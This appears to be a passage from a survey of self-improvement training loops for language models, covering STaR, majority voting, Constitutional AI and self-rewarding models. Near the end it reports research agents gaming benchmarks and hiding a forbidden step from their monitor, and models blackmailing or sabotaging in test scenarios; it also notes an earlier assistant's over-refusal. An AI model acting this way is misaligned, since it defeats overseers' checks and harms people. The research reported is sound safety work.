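When no real text can serve as the target, the outputs have to be sorted. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 to write statements of everyday cause and effect, such as that a person who starts running gets in shape. The largest version of GPT-3 produced 165,000 events from 100 examples. A smaller version then wrote ten completions for each event under each of seven headings, including what the person needed beforehand and what might prevent the event. Removing duplicates left about 6.5 million statements, at an estimated cost of $6,000. A comparable collection written by people had about 600,000 statements and cost roughly $40,000.

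Human raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's statements and 86.8% of those written by people. To close that gap, the researchers collected human verdicts on 10,000 of GPT-3's statements and trained a separate model, RoBERTa, to predict them. This critic then filtered the whole collection. West and colleagues write the result as

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x) · A(x),

where A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts statement x and 0 if it doesn't. This is the target distribution of a self-evaluation loop, except that the weight comes from human labels.

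The last step was to train GPT-2 XL, a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, on each version of the collection and ask it to complete new events.

| Training collection | Statements | Accepted by raters | Trained model's completions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
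| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

GPT-3's own completions of the same events were accepted 73.3% of the time, so even the model trained on its unfiltered output did better. West and colleagues suggest that the small model may have benefited from specializing in one kind of task, but they didn't test this. The filter's effect is clearer, because the strict version left fewer than half as many statements to train on and still raised the model's acceptance rate by 9 points.

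Strict filtering slightly increased the variety of the statements, though it might have been expected to leave only safe, similar ones. When the researchers removed statements that overlapped heavily in wording with others, 68% of the unfiltered collection remained, compared with 80% of the strictly filtered one. They think that GPT-3 may fall back on stock sentence patterns when it writes something inconsistent. Besides catching awkward phrasing, the critic could reject a statement whose two halves were fine separately but contradictory together, such as that X can't find his shirt and is therefore wearing a shirt.

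This experiment shows that selecting among a model's outputs can produce better training data than using them all, and in this case better data than human writing. It doesn't show whether the model could have made the selection itself, because the critic learned from people. GPT-3 was also not retrained on the selected outputs.

### An answer key as the filter

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did return the selected outputs to the model that wrote them, and repeated the process. Their aim was to teach a model to reason in writing before it answers. Few datasets contain such reasoning, which they call a rationale, but many contain questions with known answers. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, uses the answers to select the rationales:

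1. The model sees about ten worked examples and then writes a rationale and an answer for each training question.
2. If the answer matches the key, the rationale goes into the training set.
3. If it doesn't, the model gets the question again with the correct answer marked as a hint, and writes a rationale that leads to it. If it reaches the right answer this time, this rationale goes into the training set too, with the hint removed.
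4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the training set, and the result writes the rationales for the next round.

Restarting training from the original model each time prevents overfitting from building up, although the training data still comes from the latest version. The retry in step 3, called rationalization, addresses a limit on all loops that filter outputs. A question the model fails in every round never enters the training set, and progress stops once the model finds no new solutions.

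The filter amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let r be the rationale, ŷ the model's answer and y the correct one, and give a reward of 1 when ŷ = y and 0 otherwise. The change in the weights that raises the average reward fastest is the average of

1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x),

where 1(ŷ = y) is the reward and ∇ log p is the direction that makes this rationale and answer more likely. For a wrong answer the product is zero, so training ignores it. STaR only approximates this average, because it takes the model's single most likely attempt at each question and makes several updates on the same batch.

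The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR raised the score to 68.8% without the hinted retries and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, STaR with hints raised the score from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers. The hints added little on GSM8K, where the version without them reached 10.1% after 36 rounds.

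Addition shows most clearly how success in one round makes the next possible. GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right at first. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 answers with no working shown. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. GPT-2 couldn't learn even addition this way, because a loop that keeps only correct answers works only if the model already reaches some of them by reasoning rather than luck.

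An answer key checks only the answer, not the reasoning. This matters little for addition problems, because a mistake in the working almost always gives a wrong sum. On multiple-choice questions with five options, however, a random guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of such questions and guesses on the rest. Filtering by the answer key then keeps the 60% and another 8% that were lucky guesses, so about one in eight of the kept rationales is bad. With yes-or-no questions, the share would be one in four. Zelikman and colleagues call filtering out bad reasoning in such settings an open problem.

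One of the paper's examples is a question about where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home. The model reasoned that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded, correctly, that the answer was a tree. Other rationales restated the question and then named the right option. Sampling at a higher temperature produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. The written working that the model learned from these samples eventually became meaningless, and progress stalled.

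On average, though, the reasoning seems to have improved. Zelikman and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 people to rank the rationales. They were 30% more likely to rank the later version above the earlier one. The test was small, and the researchers call it preliminary. STaR may also worsen calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline for newer methods, describes STaR's gains as often coming with a large loss of calibration.

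### A majority vote in place of the key

Zelikman and colleagues suggested that a majority vote among the model's own answers might replace the answer key, so that STaR could run on questions without known answers. The voting method came from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which used it to answer questions without retraining the model. The model reasons through a question many times and gives the most common final answer. With LaMDA, a Google model of 137 billion parameters, faulty worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a vote over 40 attempts raised it to 23.4%. Low agreement among the answers was also a useful sign that the model was unsure.

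Later in 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues used the vote to select training data in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. (This is a different Huang from the first author of the 2023 study on revision.) Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM made 32 attempts at each training question, and the researchers kept every attempt that ended in the most common answer. They put each one into four formats, two with the reasoning and two with only the answer, and fine-tuned the model once on the result. They used correct answers only to measure accuracy after training.

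| Test | One attempt, before | Vote, before | One attempt, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 73.5% | 82.1% |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 70.6% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 86.4% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A3 (does one sentence follow from another?) | 60.6% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

Judging by the first three columns, most of the gain probably came from training the model to give in one attempt the answer it had previously reached by voting. Suppose a model gets a question right in 45% of its attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 30%. The vote will usually pick the right answer, and a model that imitated the winning attempts perfectly would then be right every time. If the two figures were swapped, the vote would usually pick the wrong answer, and the model would learn to give that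 answer every time. Over many questions, perfect imitation would make a single attempt as accurate as the vote had been. On GSM8K, one attempt after training scored 73.5%, close to the 74.4% that the vote scored before training.

Copying the vote can't explain the whole gain, because the vote's accuracy also rose, to 82.1%. The model improved on six tests whose questions it had not trained on, in one case from 68.8% to 79.2%, so some of what it learned evidently applied beyond the training questions. The written reasoning seems to have been important, since training on answers alone raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K only to 61.6%.

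The method can train a model on a wrong answer if that answer wins the vote. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the damage is limited. On the GSM8K training questions, answers with more votes were more often correct. Wrong answers that won tended to do so with fewer votes, so they contributed fewer examples. An answer that wins with 30 of 32 votes adds 30 attempts to the training set, while one that wins with 10 adds 10. This limits the damage only as long as the model's mistakes are scattered across different answers.

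UL2, a smaller and weaker public model, gained much less. Its single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, and on a few measures training slightly lowered accuracy. The vote scored only 6.4% on GSM8K, so training on its answers could add little there. But on a set of school science questions, the vote was 5 points more accurate than a single attempt, and training raised single-attempt accuracy by only 1 point, so a more accurate vote doesn't guarantee a similar gain from training. Huang and colleagues attribute UL2's smaller gains to its size.

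They also tried training without the human-written questions. Given 10 real GSM8K problems, PaLM wrote more like them and trained on those for which its answers agreed strongly. Its single-attempt score rose from 56.5% to 66.2%, short of the 73.5% it reached with real questions. After training, the best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2, which the researchers attribute to the model's attempts having become more alike. That makes a second round less promising, because voting helps less when the attempts are nearly identical.

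Later methods use the vote differently. *Semantic Voting* (2025) lists one that trains on pairs of the most and least popular answers, and another that uses the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, so a model can raise its reward by giving the same answer more often. All these voting methods need answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good essays on the same subject are unlikely to match word for word, so counting identical answers can't find a majority among them.

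### One question through both filters

Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with a restaurant bill. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four main courses at $20 each, and tips 20%. The food costs $90 and the tip is $18, so they spend $108. The model gets this right in two of the three attempts shown. In the third, it leaves out the appetizer, adds a $16 tip to the $80 for the main courses, and answers $96.

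STaR would take one attempt and accept it if the answer matched the key, $108. If the answer were $96, STaR would reject it and have the model try again with $108 as a hint. The model might then correct its mistake by including the appetizer. Or it might write that the main courses cost $80, the appetizer $10 and the tip $16, "so the total is $108". Those figures add up to $106 and the tip is too low, but the attempt would still enter the training set because its final number matches the key. The hint would be left out, so the model would appear to have reached the answer unaided.

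Zelikman and colleagues found a case of this when they included some examples with hints in training. In one question, Billy has bought coffee and is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the model must choose where he might be. The options include an airport and a train station, and the answer key lists train station. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport and that the answer was therefore the train station. It had learned that the hinted option was always right, regardless of the reasoning. The question is ambiguous, and airport is arguably the better answer, so the key may have been wrong.

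In the majority vote, $108 wins by two to one, and both correct attempts go into the training set. But suppose that in 32 attempts the model leaves out the appetizer 18 times, getting $96, and gets $108 only 14 times. The vote then selects $96, and the model is trained on 18 solutions with the same mistake and none of the 14 correct ones. STaR's answer key would have rejected those 18. Like the key, the vote checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the popular answer through bad reasoning counts as much as any other.

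### Which experiments closed the loop

Of the experiments from these two years described so far, only the majority-vote study by Huang and colleagues relied on the model's own judgement, using its votes to select the training data. It ran for only one round, so the updated model never selected data for another. STaR and the translation work ran for many rounds, but STaR relied on an answer key and the translation work on real sentences. Together, these experiments made it plausible that a model could improve over many rounds by its own judgement, but none of them tested this.

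| Experiment | Scorer | Weights changed | Rounds | Outside measure | Part of the loop tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schick and colleagues, self-diagnosis and self-debiasing | The model | No | None | Toxicity service, human raters | Scoring, and its use while writing |
| Askell and colleagues, context distillation | None | Yes | 1 | Toxicity detector, human preference | Update |
| Han and colleagues, translation | None, apart from a length filter | Yes | 40 after the first training | BLEU against human translations | Generation and update |
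| West and colleagues, commonsense statements | Critic trained on human labels | Yes, in a different model | 1 | Human raters | All four steps, with an outside scorer and no return to the generator |
| Zelikman and colleagues, STaR | Answer key | Yes | 16 for addition, 36 or more for GSM8K | Answers to test questions | Full loop, on an outside judgement |
| Saunders and colleagues, critiques | The model, trained on human examples | Only on human examples | None | Human labellers | Scoring and revision |
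| Kadavath and colleagues, P(True) | The model | No | None | Known answers, unit tests | Scoring |
| Huang and colleagues, majority vote | The model's own votes | Yes | 1 | Answers to test questions | Full loop on its own judgement, once |

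## Critique, revision and preference labels written by the model

A majority vote can select training data only when a program can check whether two answers match, so it can't teach an assistant how to respond to a request for help with a crime. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models judge responses to such requests against a list of short written principles, which they called a constitution, and trained an assistant on those judgements. They aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels marking which answers were harmful.

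Anthropic's earlier assistant learned harmlessness from crowdworkers' comparisons, and it often refused to discuss sensitive subjects. Researchers would normally have had to collect new comparisons to correct this, but they can change a constitution by rewriting a few sentences.

The researchers first wrote 438 pairs of responses, ranked each pair for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and tested whether models could pick the better response. Larger models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Their accuracy approached that of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match it.

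### Phase one: criticise and rewrite

Training starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it tends to comply with harmful requests. In the paper's main example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A standard instruction then tells the model to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. A second instruction tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version gives the same reasons for advising the user against hacking.

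Each training example pairs the original request with the rewritten answer. It leaves out the first answer and the critique, so the new model learns to give the better answer straight away. The rewrite can also be critiqued and rewritten again. The researchers ran four rounds per request, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, one with no assistant training, on the rewrites from all four rounds, along with ordinary answers from the helpful model to preserve helpfulness.

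The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The second rewrite describes stealing as "unethical and illegal", but the next critique is that the answer should point out that theft is illegal. The fourth critique is that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, and the final version leaves it out. Most of the improvement came from the first rewrite, which usually removed most of the harmful content.

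A preference model trained on human comparisons rated the answers more harmless after each rewrite, though also less helpful. Bai and colleagues then skipped the critique and asked for a rewrite directly. Small models produced more harmful rewrites without a critique, but skipping it made no noticeable difference for large models. A large model could evidently fix these answers without an accurate explanation of what was wrong. Saunders and colleagues had similarly found that models could detect flaws in summaries that their critiques didn't describe. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

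### Phase two: compare and reward

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. Suppose answer A to the wifi request only refuses, while answer B refuses, explains the harm and suggests asking the neighbour to share the connection. A feedback model reads the request, both answers and a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. It then completes the sentence "The answer is:" with A or B. If it gives B three times the probability of A, the pair's label is 0.75 in favour of B.

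These labels train a preference model. With p as the label for B and d as B's score minus A's, the loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the label and d is the difference between the two scores. For a label of 0.75, the best difference is therefore about 1.1. Rounding the label up to 1 would remove this limit, and training would keep pushing the scores apart. The unrounded labels gave much better results. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

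When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing an answer, it gave its choice a probability close to 1. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a score lead of 4.6, and assistants trained on such labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the model's choices but capped the lead at about 0.4.

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to score highly with the preference model. On the wifi request, answers like B score higher than answers like A, so they become more likely. The feedback model labels answers only once, before this stage, and the preference model then stays fixed. In the main version, the feedback model was a separate pretrained model, so improvements in the assistant didn't change the standard. The researchers suggested repeating the labelling as the assistant changed, but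 left that to future work.

### What people still supplied

The method removed human labels for harmlessness only. People still contributed much of the other material:

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests designed to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Ordinary requests, phase one | 135,296 | none |
| Principles | 16 for rewriting, 16 for comparing | none |
| Rewritten answers | none | four per harmful request, about 731,000 |
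| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | none |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | none | 182,831 |
| Extra requests for reinforcement learning | none | 965,442 |

The helpful model that wrote the first answers and the critiques was trained on human comparisons. The researchers also put worked examples in the prompts, partly because the model sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a rewrite. Even the labels written entirely by a model relied indirectly on human judgement, because the feedback model learned what counts as harmful from human writing.

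### The results and their limits

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and picked the better response at each turn, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. After phase one alone, the assistant was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than one trained on human comparisons for both qualities. After phase two, it was significantly more harmless than both of those models, and at any level of helpfulness it was less harmful than the models trained on human feedback. It almost never evaded a question. The version trained on labels that came from written reasoning was slightly more harmless still, and slightly less helpful.

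The comparison with human feedback was not quite fair. The crowdworkers who judged the assistants were told to prefer an explained refusal over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The rival assistant was trained on human comparisons from an earlier period, when workers picked the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and think it lowered the rival's scores. Their experiment shows that labels from a model were good enough to train a harmless assistant, but not that such labels are better than human ones collected under the same instructions.

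Training for too long also made the assistant harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers. The preference model evidently scored such phrases highly whether or not they suited the conversation. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by using all 16 principles when labelling. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023), which lists the principles used for the first Claude models, describes the same fault, which the company also addressed by adding principles against "preachy" or condemnatory answers. In both cases, people had to notice the fault before they could change the principles to correct it. Anthropic also found that long, specific principles tended to work less well than broad ones.

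### A scorer that learns with the generator

A fixed preference model can't get better at judging as the assistant gets better at answering. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried to remove this limit by training one model, Meta's open Llama 2 70B, to both answer prompts and judge the answers, so that each update changed the judge too.

The first version, M1, was trained on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection, and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. For the second set, a model trained on the human answers judged other human answers from the collection, and the researchers kept the evaluations that agreed with the human rankings. This method resembles STaR, but uses human rankings instead of an answer key.

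From then on, the model scored its own answers using a prompt that adds up points:

1. The answer is relevant.
2. It covers a substantial part of the question.
3. It is useful on the basic points.
4. It is clear, comprehensive and written as an AI assistant would write it.
5. It is expert, engaging and free of irrelevant material.

The model justifies its total in up to 100 words and then gives the score. A model trained only on the human-written answers agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used this prompt. Agreement fell to 26.6% with a different prompt, which described five levels of quality and asked the model to choose one, and the model's scores then correlated negatively with the human rankings.

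Each round used new requests written by another model, Llama 2-Chat. The model being trained wrote four answers to each request and scored every answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became the better and worse members of a training pair, unless all four tied, in which case the request produced no pair. M1's judgements produced 3,964 pairs, which were used to train M2 by DPO, and M2's produced 6,942 pairs, which were used to train M3. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first used only the seed data, so the model trained on its own scores twice.

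| Measure | Human answers only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | not reported | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answers | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.0% | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
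| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.4% | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

In direct comparisons on 256 requests, M2 beat M1 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, and the rest were ties. M3 then beat M2 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. M3 also scored higher against GPT-4 Turbo than Llama 2-Chat, which scored 13.9% and which Meta built from the same base model using more than a million human annotations.

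These gains depended on training the model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it on 11,254 answers that had received a perfect score, it did no better than a model trained only on the human answers, which supports the argument that a model also needs to learn from its worse outputs. Human examples of judging also mattered. Without them, the model tended to score answers 4 out of 5, so few answers differed enough in score to form a pair. The loop then produced only 541 pairs in one round and 429 in the next, and the resulting models were much weaker.

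### Did the judging improve?

Agreement with human rankings rose in both self-scored rounds, by a total of 3 percentage points, although neither round added new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues think the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general, and describe the process as "a kind of virtuous circle". The human examples of judging had already produced a larger gain of 13.6 points. Other measures levelled off sooner. For example, M2 and M3 each reproduced the full human ranking for 14.3% of requests.

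The test also used answers written by people, but in the loop the model judges its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues had found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. M3 could therefore have become better at ranking the Open Assistant answers without becoming much better at ranking its own.

Later in 2024, Wu and colleagues tried to train the judging directly in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. They gave a smaller Llama model a third role, in which it compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the better one. Each round then trains the model on pairs of chosen and rejected judgements as well as pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Wu and colleagues reported gains in both judging and answering, but the same model still fills all three roles. If it rates confident answers as correct, it may also prefer judgements that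 reward confidence, and the third role would then reinforce the mistake.

### Longer answers and model judges

By the third version, the self-rewarding model's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's. Yuan and colleagues warn that length is known to correlate with estimated quality and may have contributed to the gains, but they did not report results corrected for it. A longer answer can be better because it covers more of the question, but some of the added length may come from the scoring prompt, which rewards coverage. The loop would then lengthen the answers in every round, and a final judge with the same bias would score them as improvements. Wu and colleagues addressed this by favouring shorter answers among those with high scores, and reported win rates adjusted for length.

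GPT-4 was that final judge for all the main win rates. It was judging Llama's text, which removed the risk of favouring its own, but it could still favour the same styles as Llama. Claude 2 also affected the training itself, because its judgments of intermediate versions during each round helped decide when to stop.

Human judges agreed with GPT-4 that later versions had a larger advantage over the model trained only on human answers. This is the best evidence that the gains were real, although it comes from only 50 requests and the judges were the researchers themselves. They did not know which model had written each answer, but they could see how long it was.

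On nine tests with fixed answers, scores fell after each self-scored round on seven, stayed level on one and rose slightly on one. Yuan and colleagues describe the results as roughly similar to the starting point and note that the training requests had little to do with these tests. They also point out that several of the tests only check which of a few given options the model finds most probable, and don't require it to write an answer. But scores also fell on GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model does write one. The loop produced answers that judges preferred while the model became slightly less accurate, and the self-scores did not reveal the loss of accuracy.

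A model can also improve for reasons other than the feedback itself. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma and colleagues examined a popular two-stage recipe in which a model first learns to imitate another model's answers, often GPT-3.5's, and then trains on the judgements of a stronger model, often GPT-4. They found that almost all the improvement in the second stage came from the judge being stronger than the model that wrote the answers, so the trained model was mostly learning from the stronger model indirectly. Imitating GPT-4's answers worked better than the full recipe.

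This criticism applies less directly to self-rewarding models, where no stronger model scores the answers, but their first stage may have a similar weakness. M1 had learned to imitate 3,200 answers by volunteers, and the base model may already have been capable of better ones. Some of the later gain could therefore come from ability that the first stage left unused. Because their method helped little with mathematics and logic, Yuan and colleagues also suggest that it mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. To separate this effect from any further improvement, researchers could train the same model on better starting answers and measure how much the loop still adds.

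### How developers use these loops now

Developers now use these methods on their main models, usually alongside other kinds of training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a self-critique reward to train Kimi K2, released in 2025. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the model compared its own answers in pairs using written criteria, and the resulting ranking supplied the reward. Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks whose results a program can check, with the aim of improving its judgement on tasks that have no such check. Unlike the self-rewarding model, the critic therefore received outside information throughout training.

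In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a constitution, a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations, example answers, rankings of possible answers and material that teaches the constitution, all of which can help train later versions. Anthropic also asked earlier Claude models for comments on the document, so models now have some influence on the standard as well as on the judgements made with it.

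Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured what some of this material does. They tested models in invented situations where an AI working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different data:

| Training data | Rate of misconduct after training |
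|---|---|
| Similar situations, keeping only responses that a model judge found acceptable | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with responses written under an added instruction about ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, with answers rewritten to fit the constitution | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Filtering alone achieved little (first row), even though every response in that dataset avoided the misconduct. Filtering by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this preference model, like Claude itself at the time, had a poor sense of proper behaviour in such situations, which is the fault the filtering was supposed to remove.

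Rewriting worked much better. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the advice by writing a user's dilemma, improving the wording and answering it. It then reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer. This is close to the first phase of Constitutional AI but uses a much fuller standard. Without the final rewrite, training on the advice barely changed the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think the better answers worked because they explained why one course of action was right instead of only showing it. The advice data was also about a tenth of the size of the dataset in the first row and looked much less like the test, so the model probably didn't just memorise how to pass it. The researchers caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and that this training can't replace well-designed rewards in reinforcement learning.

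Models have also begun to design training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, checked its score and tried again.

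People set the measure of success. The researchers chose the faults and selected three to five benchmarks for each one. For a benchmark b, the score was

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covered. If a model started at 0.6 and reached 0.8, it had closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scored zero, where an ordinary average would give 53%. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program did the scoring. Some of the benchmarks used a language model as the grader, but the agents couldn't decide for themselves that a method had worked.

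The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. When the agents had only one benchmark to work towards, the improvement did not carry over. The best methods also outscored proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their proposals, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, and a noisy test makes the best of that many look better than it is.

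Some agents tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the monitor that approved their code. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs and excluded those runs. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that a different model or a person would have caught.

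Most of these experiments trained other companies' models, but one came closer to a model family training itself: Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, the trained model approached the released model's scores on the ten faults, though the experiment did not measure any other faults.

Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. Much other safety research has no such benchmark, so someone has to judge whether an argument or result is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research of that kind could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers could then train the next model in the mistaken belief that it was safe.

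## When the loop improves the model

In the self-rewarding experiment, judges preferred each new version of the model, but accuracy declined on several tests, so the same loop can improve a model in one respect and harm it in another. Simple arithmetic shows what determines whether a loop reduces or amplifies a given kind of error.

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is correct. The scorer accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f (plain numbers here, not the round and the model of the earlier formulas). Of all the answers, a share pt is then correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. If the retrained model reproduces the accepted set, its new share of correct answers is

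p′ = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the correct share divided by the wrong share:

p′/(1 − p′) = (t/f) · p/(1 − p).

Each round multiplies the odds by t/f. If p = 0.60, the odds start at 1.5. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, one round doubles the odds to 3, so 75% of answers are correct, and a second round doubles them again, giving 86%. If the scorer instead favors the model's habitual mistake, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.9, the first round lowers the odds from 1.5 to 1 and accuracy to 50%. A second round would lower accuracy to 40%.

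A scorer can make many mistakes and still help, because only the ratio of its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers matters. A strict scorer that accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones misjudges 46% of the answers in this example, yet it triples the odds that a kept answer is correct and raises accuracy to 82%. A lenient scorer that accepts 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones misjudges only 39%, but it raises accuracy only to 61%. The strict scorer's drawback is that it keeps just 22% of the answers.

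For the same reason, a scorer's accuracy is a poor predictor of its usefulness. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, argue that such loops work because evaluating text is easier for language models than generating it. They had models write a sentence using a few given concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, then had the same models judge whether the sentences were right.

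| Model | Sentences that people judged correct | Accuracy of the model's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, 780 million parameters | 27% | 42% |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | 39% | 54% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 60% | 66% |

The verdicts were correct more often than the sentences at every model size. But a scorer that rejected everything would have correctly judged 73% of the smallest model's sentences and 61% of the middle-sized model's, so these figures don't establish that t was larger than f. The training results are better evidence. When Pang and colleagues used the model's own evaluations as the reward, its accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%.

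### Why the ratio does not stay fixed

The odds formula assumes that the retrained model imitates the accepted answers perfectly. If so, training has no effect when the scorer accepts right and wrong answers equally often, or when there is no scorer. In practice, training can still change the model. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that grew steadily more confident when it trained on its own answers. Most of the effect came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a common sampling setting that leaves out the least likely tokens. When the model trained on each answer only once and no tokens were left out, its confidence stayed flat.

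The formula also treats all questions alike, so it does not account for the problem noted with P(True), that a scorer may recognise easy questions rather than right answers.

The most doubtful assumption is that t and f stay fixed from round to round. They can change even if the scorer stays the same. Suppose again that 60% of answers are correct and the scorer accepts 80% of them. Half of the wrong answers contain an obvious slip, and the scorer rejects all of these. The other half contain a subtle slip that the scorer can't detect, so it accepts 80% of them too. Overall f is 0.4, and the first round raises accuracy to 75% as before. Every remaining wrong answer now contains a subtle slip, so f has risen to 0.8, the same as t. The second round therefore leaves accuracy at 75% instead of raising it to 86%.

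A better generator also tends to make mistakes that are harder to catch. When Song and colleagues kept the same scorer but used a more capable generator, the scorer's choices brought a smaller gain. Gains also shrank within a single set of answers in their knockout tournaments. Each round generally added less than the one before, because the remaining answers were increasingly those that the scorer overrated.

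### Measuring the gap

To measure how much a scorer has to offer, Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as

gap = J(target) − J(model),

where J is average true quality and the target is the model's own output reweighted by the scores. In the simple model above, the gap is p′ − p, or 15 percentage points in the first round of the good example. If the update fails to match the quality of the target by some error ε, the improvement from one round is at least the gap minus ε. They also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain only 1 point, and its few errors are probably subtle.

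Separating the gap from the update matters because training can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the gap. In the first round of one experiment, two models improved by more than their gap. Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to answers in the format the test required, rather than to better mathematics.

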